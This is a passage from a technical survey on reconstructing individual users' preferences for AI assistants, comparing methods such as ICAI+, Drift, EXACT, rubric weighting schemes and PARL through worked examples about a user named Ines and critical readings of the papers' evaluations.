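Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tried to improve the principles themselves. Their version, ICAI+, tests candidates early on a small sample and discards the poor ones. If a principle is only moderately accurate (usually between 55% and 65%), a model rewrites it using examples of where it succeeded and failed. Ines's "is shorter" principle was right in three of the four relevant cases (75%), so ICAI+ would not rewrite it, and it would never get its exception for repairs.

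The new principles applied to more comparisons and were individually more accurate, but together they raised held-out accuracy only from 64.5% to 65.5%, with a margin of error of about two points on each figure. These figures are averages over three datasets and six models. The datasets pool the choices of many people, so the results do not show how well the method recovers one person's preferences.

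Clifford and colleagues also found that a principle does not have a fixed meaning. When two models both classed a principle as relevant to a pair of responses, their judgements of which response it favoured matched about 73% of the time. Judgements from repeated runs of the same model matched 81% of the time. Different models also produced different lists of principles from the same data, and the lists reproduced the choices about equally well.

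### Drift gives each attribute a weight

A system can avoid open-ended proposals by starting with a fixed list of attributes and estimating only how much each matters to the user. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses 41 short prompts. The neutral prompt is "You are an AI assistant", and the others add one attribute each, such as "You are an empathetic AI assistant".

No judge model has to read the responses. Drift instead uses a small language model to calculate how likely each response would be under each prompt. If π(y | x, s) is the probability of response y to question x under prompt s, the score for attribute i is

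rᵢ(y) = log π(y | x, sᵢ) − log π(y | x, s₀)

where s₀ is the neutral prompt. Suppose the van response Ines chose has a log-probability of −150 under the neutral prompt and −142 under the "concise" prompt. Its score for concision is +8. If the rejected response goes from −400 to −406, its score is −6, and the comparison counts 14 points in favour of concision.

Drift adds up each attribute's differences over all of the user's comparisons, then scales the totals to get weights whose squares sum to 1. This is fast and needs no training, but it does not resolve the ambiguity. If concise responses are usually also direct, both attributes get credit even if the user cares about only one. Kim and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which estimates all the weights jointly and so could in principle divide the credit, but it was unstable with few examples.

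To write a response, Drift compares the small model's next-word predictions under each attribute's prompt with those under the neutral prompt, and adds the weighted differences to the main model's predictions. The weights can be negative, so Drift can steer the response away from an attribute as well as towards it.

The researchers tested Drift on PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,400 people compared responses from 21 language models, often on controversial topics. PRISM has about 20 comparisons per person, so the researchers chose six people with more than 50. For one of them, Drift reached 70% accuracy with 50 examples. Reward models trained separately for each person did little better than chance.

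The weights are easy to read but easy to overinterpret. One participant, who used language models only to learn languages, had weights of +1.46 for "concise", −1.19 for "old-fashioned" and −1.09 for "proverb". Kim and colleagues suggest that old-fashioned English and proverbs could hinder a learner. But many people who aren't learning a language would also dislike them, and some learners might enjoy the proverbs.

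### EXACT picks three attributes

Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, used the same list, with the neutral "Base" as a 42nd entry. Instead of weighting every attribute, EXACT picks a set of three for each comparison and adds their names to the user's question, for example "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic". If the user preferred response y_w to response y_l, it looks for the set A that maximises

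log π(y_w | x, A) − log π(y_l | x, A)

EXACT looks for the three attributes, from a list of 42, that together most raise the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. There are 11,480 possible sets of three, so EXACT uses a greedy search. It picks the best single attribute, then twice adds the attribute that most improves the set. This requires only 42 + 41 + 40 = 123 evaluations.

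Suppose "Concise" improves the score for one of Ines's choices by 9, "Direct" by 8 and "Realist" by 5. The search selects "Concise" first. Suppose "Direct" now adds only 2, because concise responses tend to be direct anyway, while "Realist" still adds 4. The search then selects "Realist" second. Unlike Drift, EXACT scores an attribute low if it mostly repeats one already selected.

A greedy search can miss the best set, for instance when two attributes are useful only together. Yu and colleagues show how much it can lose. Let F(A) be the improvement in the score from adding set A, compared with no attributes at all. If S is the greedy set and S* is the best set of the same size, then

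F(S) ≥ (1 − e^−γ) F(S*)

γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much attributes depend on one another. For any group of attributes, the gains from adding each one alone must sum to at least γ times the gain from adding them all together. If two attributes each add 1 point alone but a total of 10 points together, γ is at most 0.2.

The proof shows that each of the k steps closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap to the best score, so after k steps the fraction of the gap left is at most (1 − γ/k)^k ≤ e^−γ. The greedy set therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement when γ = 1, 39% when γ = 0.5, and 18% when γ = 0.2. When Yu and colleagues ran the full search on a dataset of Reddit summaries, the greedy sets achieved 90% to 97% of the best score.

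The proof also assumes that adding an attribute never lowers the score. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that attributes can interfere with one another, and suggest skipping any that lower the score. More importantly, the proof guarantees only that the three attributes come close to the best explanation the list can offer for a choice. It doesn't show that they were the user's reasons.

EXACT does less than Drift to resolve the ambiguity because it analyzes each comparison separately. Ines's choice about heating, where the lengths were equal, has no effect on what EXACT infers from her choice about the van. When a new question arrives, EXACT finds the most similar earlier question and reuses the three attributes it inferred there. Yu and colleagues designed it this way because one person may want different things on different topics, and in their tests it worked better than using a single set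 of attributes for everything.

### How much the PRISM result can show

On PRISM, EXACT predicted which response a user preferred more accurately than three alternatives:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt | 57.2% | 59.3% | 54.8% |
| Reward model trained for each user | 54.8% | 58.9% | 49.6% |
| Drift | 59.0% | 61.3% | 56.2% |
| EXACT | 66.6% | 65.9% | 66.4% |

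The test was small. Yu and colleagues drew three samples of ten users, with about 20 comparisons per user, and used 80% of the comparisons for inference and 20% for testing. That leaves about four test pairs per user, or about 120 in all. With Llama, EXACT's lead over Drift is about nine of those 120 pairs.

At an accuracy of 66.6%, chance alone would make results on 40 pairs vary with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. But Yu and colleagues report standard deviations of only 0.98, 0.15 and 0.64 points for EXACT across the three samples. Such close agreement would be very surprising if the test sets were as small as the description implies.

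The split may also have helped EXACT. PRISM can include several comparisons for the same question, and the researchers divided the comparisons at random, not by question, so a test pair could share its question with a pair used for inference. EXACT would then find that earlier pair and reuse attributes it had fitted to the same question.

Drift's developers report that it works well on PRISM with 40 examples per user, but here it had about 16. It also scored responses with a much smaller model than EXACT did. Some of the gap may come from these differences rather than from how each method uses its attributes.

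A second dataset contained people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with 20 to 100 comparisons per user. On this dataset, EXACT scored 65.1% and Drift 58.7% with Llama, but with Qwen the separately trained reward models beat EXACT by half a point. Some of the paper's examples label Reddit posts as PRISM and chatbot questions as the summary dataset, so it is uncertain which results belong to which dataset. Together, the results are a reason to try short lists of attributes, but they do not establish a gain of seven or eight points, and another analysis of PRISM found much smaller gains.

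### What a fixed list leaves out

With a fixed list, a system can compare users directly. If Ines has a weight of 0.6 for "Concise" and another user has 0.2, both numbers refer to the same prompt and the same model. An open-ended method might write "prefers brevity" for one person and "dislikes padding" for another, and someone has to decide whether these mean the same thing. A fixed list also limits the number of coincidental matches, because the system tests 41 possibilities rather than the hundreds a model might propose.

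But it can't name what it omits. Ines's four statements fare unevenly on the Drift list:

| Ines's statement | Nearest attribute on the list |
|---|---|
| Put the answer in the first sentence | "Direct", which the list defines as a firm and directive tone |
| Keep the response under 150 words | "Concise", without the limit |
| Leave out praise | "Sycophant", with a negative weight |
| Give concrete figures | None, though "Realist" and "Engineer" come closest |

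EXACT would do worse than Drift on praise because it can only add attributes and cannot express "not sycophantic". Its list of 42 attributes is also incomplete. Several examples in the EXACT paper use attributes that are not on the list, including "Specific", which is close to what Ines wants when she asks for figures.

Covering many qualities seems to matter more than measuring each one precisely. Kim and colleagues compared their 41 improvised prompts with five attributes from HelpSteer2, a dataset built specifically to measure qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The five attributes gave more reliable scores but predicted individual users' choices less accurately.

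Some newer methods derive the list from the data. For each type of choice, Wojtowicz and colleagues had a model give reasons for both options in many pairs, then condensed the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions that all users share. They tested this with real people, who each made 20 choices between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. Predictions from ten named dimensions were more accurate than predictions from ten random ones, by 8.1 points for the dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. They were also at least as accurate as predictions from the ten unnamed dimensions that captured the most variation, so making the dimensions readable did not reduce accuracy. The researchers did not run this experiment on chatbot responses, where the attributes overlap most.

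In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) derive features from the responses themselves. They use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each text by a few active features, and look for features that predict people's choices. Learning how much weight each annotator gives to the more subjective features improved their predictions. In *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which uses the same technique, five to ten concepts accounted for much of the pattern in people's choices in each of six datasets. This suggests that a list with the right concepts could be much shorter than Drift's without losing much. But these concepts come from pooled choices, so they may miss a preference that only a few people have.

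### Getting better evidence

These methods all try to extract more from the same choices, but a system could instead collect choices that are easier to interpret. Ines's question about the van's insurance separated two explanations because the answers contained the same sentences in a different order. An assistant could create such pairs deliberately, changing one attribute at a time. Kim and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty about each attribute to decide which comparisons to collect next.

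The system could also ask the user for her reasons. Balepur and colleagues recommend this for specialised subjects, after their models did worst at explaining why students preferred one memory aid to another. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* combines choices with questions about which features mattered, and draws conclusions from what people leave out. Someone who says she picked a mushroom for its colour and shape probably doesn't care about its weight. Ines might say she chose the van answer because it was short and began with the recommendation. If she knows her own reasons, that leaves only one of the 31 possible sets of reasons.

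## How are separate statements scored and combined into one prediction?

Even a correct list of statements does not by itself predict which of two responses a user will choose, because each response may satisfy different statements. Suppose Ines asks whether to replace the workshop's air compressor. Answer A begins "Replace it" and compares the costs in euros, but it is 210 words long and compliments her on planning ahead. Answer B is 110 words long and has no compliments, but it gives no figures and leaves its recommendation to the end.

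| Statement | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give concrete figures | 1.2 | Yes | No |
| Put the answer in the first sentence | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Keep the response under 150 words | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Leave out praise | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Statements satisfied | | 2 | 2 |
| Total weight | | 2.0 | 0.8 |

A system that counts satisfied statements gets a tie. If it knows how much each preference matters to Ines, it can add up the weights instead, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns A's lead into a probability:

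P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.0 − 0.8)) = 0.77

It could also skip the arithmetic, give the whole list to a judge model and ask for a decision.

### One overall judgement or several small ones

Most research on these options concerns rubrics for a good response to a particular request, not lists of one person's preferences, but the arithmetic is the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses the term "implicit aggregation" for having a judge model read the whole rubric and return a single number. For example, the prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tells the judge to consider all the criteria "holistically" and rate the response from 1 to 10. This takes one call per response, while scoring four statements separately takes four. But if A gets a 7 and B gets a 6, nobody can tell whether the figures or the opening sentence made the difference.

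A judge that reads everything at once may also show a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the score for every trait. For example, a good impression of A's figures may lead the judge to overlook the compliment. Psychologists have documented this effect in human raters since 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges score one criterion at a time to avoid it.

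*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in twelve models that scored essays. The leftover correlation between a model's scores for different traits averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. On the essays that allowed a direct comparison with people, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The researchers warn against comparing such values across studies, because the same human raters got very different values under different calibrations. Separate calls are a reasonable precaution, but they can't remove the effect entirely, because the judge still reads the whole response each time.

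A judge can also write the criteria itself. *P-GenRM* (2026) prompts the judge to derive weighted criteria from a user's past choices and then score new responses. A reader can see the weights, but can't be sure that the final score follows from them.

### When minor preferences outvote an important one

Counting needs no weights, but it treats trivial and essential preferences alike. If answer B had also begun with its recommendation, it would satisfy three statements to A's two and win the count. A would still have the higher weighted score, 2.0 to 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.60 that the user prefers A. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, in which a response that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

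Minor criteria can also be harder to judge. In *Autorubric* (2026), chance-corrected agreement between two judge models was 0.48 for the least important criteria and 0.53 to 0.57 for the others. Equal weights therefore give the noisiest verdicts as much influence as the rest.

When Yang and colleagues asked a language model for the weights, accuracy on six benchmarks changed by less than one point in either direction. Their own method gives the model an easier task, which is to pick the more important of two criteria, shown in both orders. If it picks the same one both times, that criterion should get α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed number such as 2. The method then uses the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios to find the weights that best fit them, and has the model reconsider if its answers contradict one another too much. If "Give concrete figures" beat each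 of Ines's other three statements and those three tied, α = 2 would give it a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each.

This method beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 points, although the researchers chose α and the tolerance for contradictions separately for each benchmark, which may overstate the gain. The weights depend only on the request and the criteria, so two users with the same list who ask the same question get the same weights. A personal system could instead ask the user to make the comparisons ("Which matters more to you, figures or brevity?"). Comparing every pair would take six questions for four statements and 45 for ten.

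The criteria seem to matter more than their weights. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the better of two responses. Its accuracy was 55.6% without criteria and 42.9% with criteria it had written from the question alone. With more carefully refined criteria and equal weights, it reached 70.0%, and the best weighting added only 3.3 points. Reweighting also brought no consistent improvement in *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which kept the criteria and verdicts fixed. These tests measure general quality, though. Weights could make a larger difference when predicting one person's choices, because two people may both like figures and brevity but disagree about which matters more.

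### Counting the same preference twice

Suppose the system adds "Include specific numbers" to Ines's list, also with a weight of 1.2. Answer A satisfies it and B does not, so A's total rises to 3.2:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(3.2 − 0.8)) = 0.92

The prediction has risen from 77% to 92% although Ines has made no new choice. The system has counted one preference twice because two sentences describe it.

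This happens when a system sets each weight separately. Estimating all the weights together from Ines's choices avoids the problem, because a good fit would give the two statements a combined weight of about 1.2.

Without choices to fit, a system can look at how often the statements agree. Shen, Qiu and colleagues start from a bound on the probability of a wrong verdict. In its simplest form it is

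P(wrong) ≤ exp(−½ × (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

where w holds the weights, μ measures how much better than chance each criterion is, and Σ records how much the criteria's errors vary and move together. A larger ratio in the exponent means a safer verdict. Take two criteria with independent errors, equal weights, the same μ and error variances of 1. The ratio is (2μ)²/2 = 2μ². If the system adds an exact copy of the first criterion, the errors of the two copies add up, and the ratio falls to (3μ)²/5 = 1.8μ². The extra statement has made the bound worse.

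To correct for this, the researchers set the weights to Σ^(−1/2) times a column of ones, which lowers the weight of criteria that tend to agree. They estimate Σ from responses alone, so they don't need to know which response was better. A pair with a correlation of 0.8 then counts as about 1.5 criteria instead of 2. Even near-perfect copies count as about 1.4, so the correction reduces double counting without removing it. In the example above, the correction would raise the ratio from 1.8μ² to about 1.94μ².

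Correlation is also an imperfect sign of duplication. Short responses are often direct, but a user may care about brevity and directness separately, and this correction would then discount both preferences. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) removes only exact duplicates. Its rubrics come from several models playing different roles, so when they arrive at similar criteria independently, the repetition may show that the point is important. That argument doesn't apply when one model reads Ines's six choices and writes the same thing in two ways. The system would need to check whether the two statements came from different choices.

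Statements with equal weights can also affect the total unequally when a judge returns the probability that a response satisfies a criterion instead of a yes or no. A judge might give 0.95 to a response that clearly meets the word limit and 0.05 to one that clearly misses it, but 0.6 to a warm response and 0.4 to a cold one, because warmth is subtler. The judge is right about both criteria, but length changes the total by 0.9 and warmth by only 0.2. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this problem, which is easy to miss when looking only at the weights.

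### Why equal weights can do well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that precise weights matter less than people think. In tasks such as predicting students' grades, adding up a few sensible predictors with equal weights did better than expert judgement. On new cases, equal weights often did about as well as weights fitted by regression, and sometimes better.

Ines's list shows why. If her four attributes vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between the equal-weight total and her true weighted total is

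(1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) / (√4 × √(1.2² + 0.8² + 0.5² + 0.3²)) = 2.8 / 3.11 = 0.90

So a system that weights every statement equally still ranks responses much as the user would, even though her largest weight is four times her smallest. Fitted weights could do better, but with only six choices to fit them to, one careless click might change them a great deal. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from her choices. However, every statement must point in the right direction, because a preference recorded backwards makes the prediction worse and has as much weight as any other.

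### Learning weights from a few choices

A system can start with equal weights and change them only as evidence arrives. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this with Bayesian Pairwise Merging in *The Missing Coefficients*. They weight scores for qualities of a response, but the same calculation would work for a list of written statements.

The weights are at least zero and sum to 1. Before any choices, a prior spreads belief over all possible sets of weights so that each quality has the same expected weight. For each comparison, d holds the differences between the two responses' scores, scaled so that the largest is 1 in size. The probability that the user prefers the first response is

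P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·d)/τ)

where a smaller τ means more decisive choices. Multiplying the prior by the probability of every choice the user made gives an updated distribution, the posterior, and the method uses its average as the weights.

This example uses only two of Ines's preferences, figures and brevity, with τ fixed at 0.5. Every split of the weight between them is equally likely at first, so the expected weight for figures is 0.50. If she picks a long response with figures over a short one without them, the expected weight rises to 0.64, and after three such choices it reaches 0.78. Maximum likelihood, which uses the choices without a prior, would give figures all the weight after the first choice.

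The prior does not remove double counting. With four statements, each starts with an expected weight of one quarter. Adding a duplicate of one statement gives the two copies a combined expected starting weight of two fifths.

Shen, Wu and colleagues used the weights to blend specialised models, each trained for one quality. Each simulated user made 100 choices, then compared responses from a blend fitted to those choices with responses from an equal blend. Leaving out ties, these users preferred the fitted blend 91.7% of the time for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. Fitting the blend to just ten choices also brought some improvement.

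Equal weights therefore did badly here, perhaps because the method weighed 16 to 29 qualities and a given user may care little about most of them. Dawes's argument assumes that someone has already selected sensible predictors, which a short list of supported statements is meant to provide.

With 100 choices, however, simulated users preferred the Bayesian blend to the maximum-likelihood one only 28% of the time for radiology, 45% for captions and 43% for stories, even though the Bayesian weights changed less from one sample of choices to another. The prior may have pulled the weights towards qualities that the user did not care about.

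A few choices can guide a system usefully, but they leave most of the uncertainty about each weight. In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, its 90% intervals contained the true values about 89% of the time after both 10 and 25 comparisons. But intervals from the prior alone were about as accurate and as wide.

### PARL learns which statements to write

If the choice of statements matters more than their weights, a system could weight them equally and learn to write better ones. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a method called PARL.

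A language model, Qwen3-8B, reads up to ten of a user's latest texts and proposes ten statements. Its instructions require each statement to cover one attribute, allow a clear yes or no, apply to any future topic and distinguish this user from others. A judge then checks every statement against each of those texts, and only statements that pass a strict threshold are kept. The threshold can be as high as 100%, in which case a single exception removes a statement. PROSE's consistency check is more lenient because it uses only the average score.

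The score of a new text is the average of the judge's probabilities that it satisfies each surviving statement. Training compares this score for the next text the user actually wrote, y, with the scores for imitations y′ by five AI methods. These range from a model that knows nothing about the user to models trained on users' writing. The central part of the reward multiplies one term for each imitation:

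Γ = product over all y′ of 1 / (1 + e^−20(S(y) − S(y′)))

Suppose the user's own text scores 0.9. If all five imitations also score 0.9, each term is one half and Γ is 0.03. If they all score 0.8, Γ is 0.53, and if they all score 0.7, it is 0.91. Because Γ is the product of these terms, one convincing imitation keeps the reward low. The method also reduces the reward when fewer than two statements remain. One version, PARL-A, multiplies Γ by the score of the user's own text, so it rewards a good fit as well as a wide gap between that score and the imitations' scores, while PARL-B rewards only the gap.

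The researchers tested the method on Amazon reviews of films and books (2,242 users), Reddit posts (2,452 users) and news headlines (827 users). A text passes only if it satisfies every statement on the user's list. Their main measure, Max-Diff, is the pass rate of the users' own texts minus the pass rate of the best imitation method. Max-Diff values below are in percentage points.

| Source of the statements | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines |
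|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | +0.7 | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| PARL-0, trained only to fit the user | 0.0 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| PARL-A | +2.6 | +7.8 | +1.8 |
| PARL-B | +0.3 | +3.6 | +5.4 |

Only PARL-A and PARL-B ranked the user's own texts first in all three datasets. For reviews and Reddit posts, the users' texts also beat imitation methods not used in training. The users' texts beat the best imitations by a small margin and generic text by a large one. With PARL-A's statements for reviews, 93.1% of users' own texts passed, compared with 90.5% of texts from the best imitation method and 27.2% from a model given no information about the user.

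### Why fitting the user is not enough

PARL-0 leaves out Γ, so training rewards it only when the user's own text satisfies the statements. The safest way to earn that reward is to write statements that almost any text satisfies, such as "Uses complete sentences". PARL-0 wrote about ten surviving statements per user, more than twice as many as PARL-A, but they were nearly useless. For reviews, every text by the model that knew nothing about the user passed. PROSE's check has the same weakness because it also uses only the user's writing. A statement identifies a user only if other people's texts, or a model's default ones, often fail it.

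Qiu and colleagues also tested PARL-A on the Amazon reviews with its parts removed one at a time. Coverage is the share of users with at least one surviving statement.

| Version | Users' own texts that pass | Max-Diff | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PARL-A | 93.1% | +2.6 | 99.3% |
| Without the user's history | 95.3% | −1.8 | 81.1% |
| Without the consistency check | 91.6% | +1.1 | 90.5% |
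| Without training | 93.1% | +0.1 | 49.1% |

Without the user's history, more of the users' own texts pass, but so do more of the imitations, because the statements are no longer personal. Training has the largest effect on whether users have usable statements, since about half have none without it. The rows are therefore hard to compare, because the untrained version produces statements for a different and probably easier group of users. The consistency check adds 1.5 points of margin. Coverage falls without the check, even though removing a filter should leave more statements, so the change presumably affected training too.

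The margin rose with the number of past texts, from −0.7 with two to +0.2 with five and +1.9 with eight, so a new user would get little from the method.

### What PARL's check and score leave open

PARL checks its statements on the same texts that it used to write them. The check can catch a statement that misdescribes those texts, but not a coincidence that holds in all of them. If 80% of Ines's emails mention a price, there is an 11% chance that ten in a row will, and "Mentions a price" would then pass a threshold of 100%. A true habit that she follows 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing the same test. Checking on a second set of texts would catch more coincidences, but would leave fewer texts for writing the statements. The main results are more reliable because the researchers measured them on each user's later writing.

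The all-or-nothing score penalises long lists. If a text has a 95% chance of satisfying each statement independently, it passes a list of four 81% of the time and a list of ten only 60% of the time. Pass rates are therefore hard to compare between methods that write lists of different lengths. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded longer lists, the average list grew from 4.0 to 6.6 statements and the margin fell from +2.6 to −0.7. They attribute the drop to redundant or generic statements, but the scoring could also have contributed.

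The same rule magnifies small differences. When measured statement by statement, PARL-A's lead falls from 2.6 points to 0.8 for reviews and from 7.8 to 1.9 for Reddit posts.

Some of PARL's statements still combine several preferences. One published example describes a reviewer who judges films by "entertainment value, pacing, and family appropriateness".

More fundamentally, PARL learns to recognise a user's writing, which is not quite the same as predicting what she would choose. Ines may write short emails because she is busy, but welcome fuller ones from an assistant. Qiu and colleagues also compare their statements with a judge that gives one overall score, which is relevant to whether a list predicts better than a holistic description.

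### Grades instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no verdict treats near misses like complete failures. Under "Keep the response under 150 words", a 160-word response scores the same as one of 400 words. In Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, a judge instead grades each attribute from 1 to 5, and the overall score is

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

where g is the grade and the weights sum to 1. Ines's weight for length is 0.5 out of a total of 2.8, or 0.18. If the 160-word response gets a 4 for length and the 400-word one a 1, the shorter response gains 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 points, which could decide between two otherwise similar responses.

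Li and colleagues keep the direction of a preference separate from its importance. Two patients may both want plain language, but it may be essential to one and a minor convenience to the other. Both direction and importance can also change with the situation, so someone who wants technical terms while studying medicine may want plain words in an emergency. The researchers use a language model to remove redundant attributes before scoring, which reduces double counting.

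Grades can also show when a correction goes too far. In the benchmark, models question simulated users about their preferences before answering. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, the resulting responses fitted the users worse than default ones, and the researchers suggest that the models changed things that were already acceptable. If a response is simplified so much that the user finds it patronising, it would still pass a yes-or-no check for plain language, but a grade for how closely it matches her preferred level could fall.

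A judge's probability of "yes" reflects how certain the judgment is, so it can't replace a grade of how well the response follows the statement. For "Keep the response under 150 words", a probability of 0.6 indicates uncertainty about the length, not that the response is slightly too long. For length, a program can count the words and assign the grade by a fixed rule. For warmth or formality, the judge needs a description of each level, and small differences between grades may be noise.

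## Do separate statements predict a user's preferences better than one paragraph?

The evidence so far doesn't clearly show that separate statements predict a user's preferences more accurately than one paragraph. In the most direct test, splitting compound preferences into parts made almost no difference to the average quality of a model's writing. Lists do better in some other experiments, but those experiments either also trained the model that wrote the list or compared the list with something other than a paragraph. Two methods that treat a profile as a single description actually write it as bullet points.

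### What a fair test holds constant

Comparing Ines's persona paragraph with her list of four statements would be a poor test of which form predicts better, because only the paragraph ranks her preferences. If the paragraph predicted her next choice better, the ranking might be the reason rather than the form.

To find out whether the form itself matters, a researcher would need to keep five things the same:

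- the evidence, so that both profiles come from the same comparisons
- the model that writes the profiles, including its training and any checks on what it writes
- the length of the profiles
- the model that reads them, including its training
- the held-out comparisons that both profiles have to predict

The researcher also has to decide whether the list and the paragraph may differ in content. In a strict test they have the same content, so Ines's list would become "Ines wants the answer in the first sentence and fewer than 150 words, with concrete figures and no praise". This isolates the effect of form, but it removes much of what a paragraph might add, such as which preference matters more or how two preferences are linked. In a looser test, the same model would read the same comparisons and describe the user's preferences once as a list and once as a paragraph, with the same word limit.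 A developer would learn which instruction works better, but not whether form or content made the difference.

An experiment that compares statement-by-statement scores with an overall verdict based on a paragraph changes both the profile's format and how the model reads it. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need a third condition in which the model reads the list as a whole and gives one verdict.

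Small differences also require large tests. Suppose the list and the paragraph lead to different predictions for a fifth of the held-out comparisons, and one of them is two points more accurate overall. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of comparisons needed is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.02² ≈ 3,900

### Splitting compound preferences

PREDICT, which infers preferences from a user's own texts, comes closest to meeting these conditions. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared the full method with a version without the step that splits compound preferences. Both versions used the same simulated users, the same limit on revisions and the same model, GPT-4o, to infer the preferences. The spread in the table is the standard deviation across five runs.

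| Measure | Split | Compound |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: writing score | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Summaries: spread | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Summaries: similarity to true preferences | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Emails: writing score | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Emails: spread | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Emails: similarity to true preferences | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The two versions' writing scores are within about one point of each other on the 0–100 scale, where 100 represents a model with the true preferences. With five runs, the margin of error for the gap is about 5 points for summaries and 12 for emails, so there could still be a moderate difference.

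The split version gave more consistent results, and the researchers suggest that splitting imposes a helpful structure. Their other results make this explanation less convincing. Two other versions also split preferences, one comparing the user's text with a single draft throughout and the other using no draft. Their email scores had spreads of 0.27 and 0.34, about as large as the compound version's. A simpler compound version, with one inference step and no consistency check, had a spread of only 0.16.

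The difference in similarity is harder to dismiss. BERTScore measures similarity by comparing the words of two texts using a language model's internal representations of them. The form of the text can't explain the whole gain. A list of short phrases might score well just because the true preferences are also short phrases, but the split version that used no draft scored only 0.17 for summaries and 0.16 for emails, about the same as the compound versions. Splitting seems to have helped the model describe the user's preferences more accurately when it also had a draft to learn from, though the better description did not lead to better writing.

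The test's design favoured separate statements, because the simulated users' true preferences and the writing score were both divided into parts that overlapped as little as possible. A paragraph therefore had few connections between preferences to describe. Splitting still did not improve the writing, which is mild evidence against a large advantage for separate statements.

The experiment does not settle whether separate statements predict preferences better than a persona paragraph. It used compound preferences, which are usually a phrase or a sentence that joins a few attributes. It also measured how well a model wrote for a user, not whether it could predict which of two responses the user would choose.

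### A trained list against one overall score

PARL, which trains a model to write statements that distinguish a user's texts from imitations, did better than a judge that gave one overall score. Qiu and colleagues gave the judge, Qwen3-235B, the same history that PARL used but no list of statements, and had it rate each new text from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the user.

This judge worked reasonably well for Amazon reviews. It scored some generic model output above the users' own posts on Reddit, and its scores for news headlines showed no clear pattern. When scored with PARL's statements, the users' own texts ranked first in all three datasets.

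But PARL, unlike the judge, had been trained for this task. PARL's training reward doesn't require a list, so the researchers could have used the same reward to train a model that writes persona paragraphs, or to train the judge itself.

Another of their results allows a fairer comparison. Qwen3-235B wrote statements without any training, then checked texts against them. The table shows the share of texts that satisfied every statement on a user's list.

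| Source of the text | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 79.4% | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| Best imitation | 78.7% | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| Model with no information about the user | 25.6% | 37.1% | 63.6% |

The untrained list scored users' own texts and the best imitations almost the same, and for headlines it scored the imitations higher. This suggests that most of PARL's advantage with good imitations came from training. The untrained list did separate users' texts from generic ones, even for Reddit posts, where the overall judge performed poorly. Scoring statements separately may therefore help with this easier task.

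Even this comparison has problems. The untrained model produced no usable statement for between 13% and 19% of users, and the table leaves them out, while the judge had to score everyone. A rating from 1 to 5 is also coarse. A judge that gives whole numbers will probably give a 4 to both a text that deserves 4.3 and one that deserves 3.8. And neither method used a persona paragraph, so the experiment compares using a list of statements with using no written profile.

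### Turning a history into criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a model can pick the response that suits a particular user. It contains 2,830 questions, each with about five points the user wanted the answer to address. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write one response that covered these points and another that deliberately avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of response high marks for general quality, but on the user's own criteria, the responses that covered the points averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

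Raw histories made the scoring models less accurate, so the researchers trained another model, called a planner, to read the history and the current question and write down what the user would want from the answer. When the scoring models received these criteria instead of the history, their accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no information about the user.

This supports turning a history into words before using it, but it doesn't support any particular form of words. The researchers did not test a planner that wrote a paragraph. They also trained the planner on about 24,000 questions with known criteria, while the raw-history version had no such training.

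The planner's criteria also differ from statements such as "Leave out praise" because they apply to one question at a time. In one example, about a problem at work, a criterion was communication with the user's supervisor. That criterion would be useless if the same user then asked about films. Because the planner is given the question, it can leave out everything irrelevant to it. A standing profile lacks this advantage, whether it is written as separate statements or as one paragraph.

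The most informative result is that Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 72–76%, depending on the subject, to 98–99% when it was given the true criteria. A high score was likely, because the same model had written the responses to satisfy or avoid those criteria. Still, the result shows that a model can apply the right criteria almost perfectly once it has them. Most of the errors it made without them came from not knowing what the user wanted, and changing a list to a paragraph would not fix that.

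### Value profiles are lists that a model reads whole

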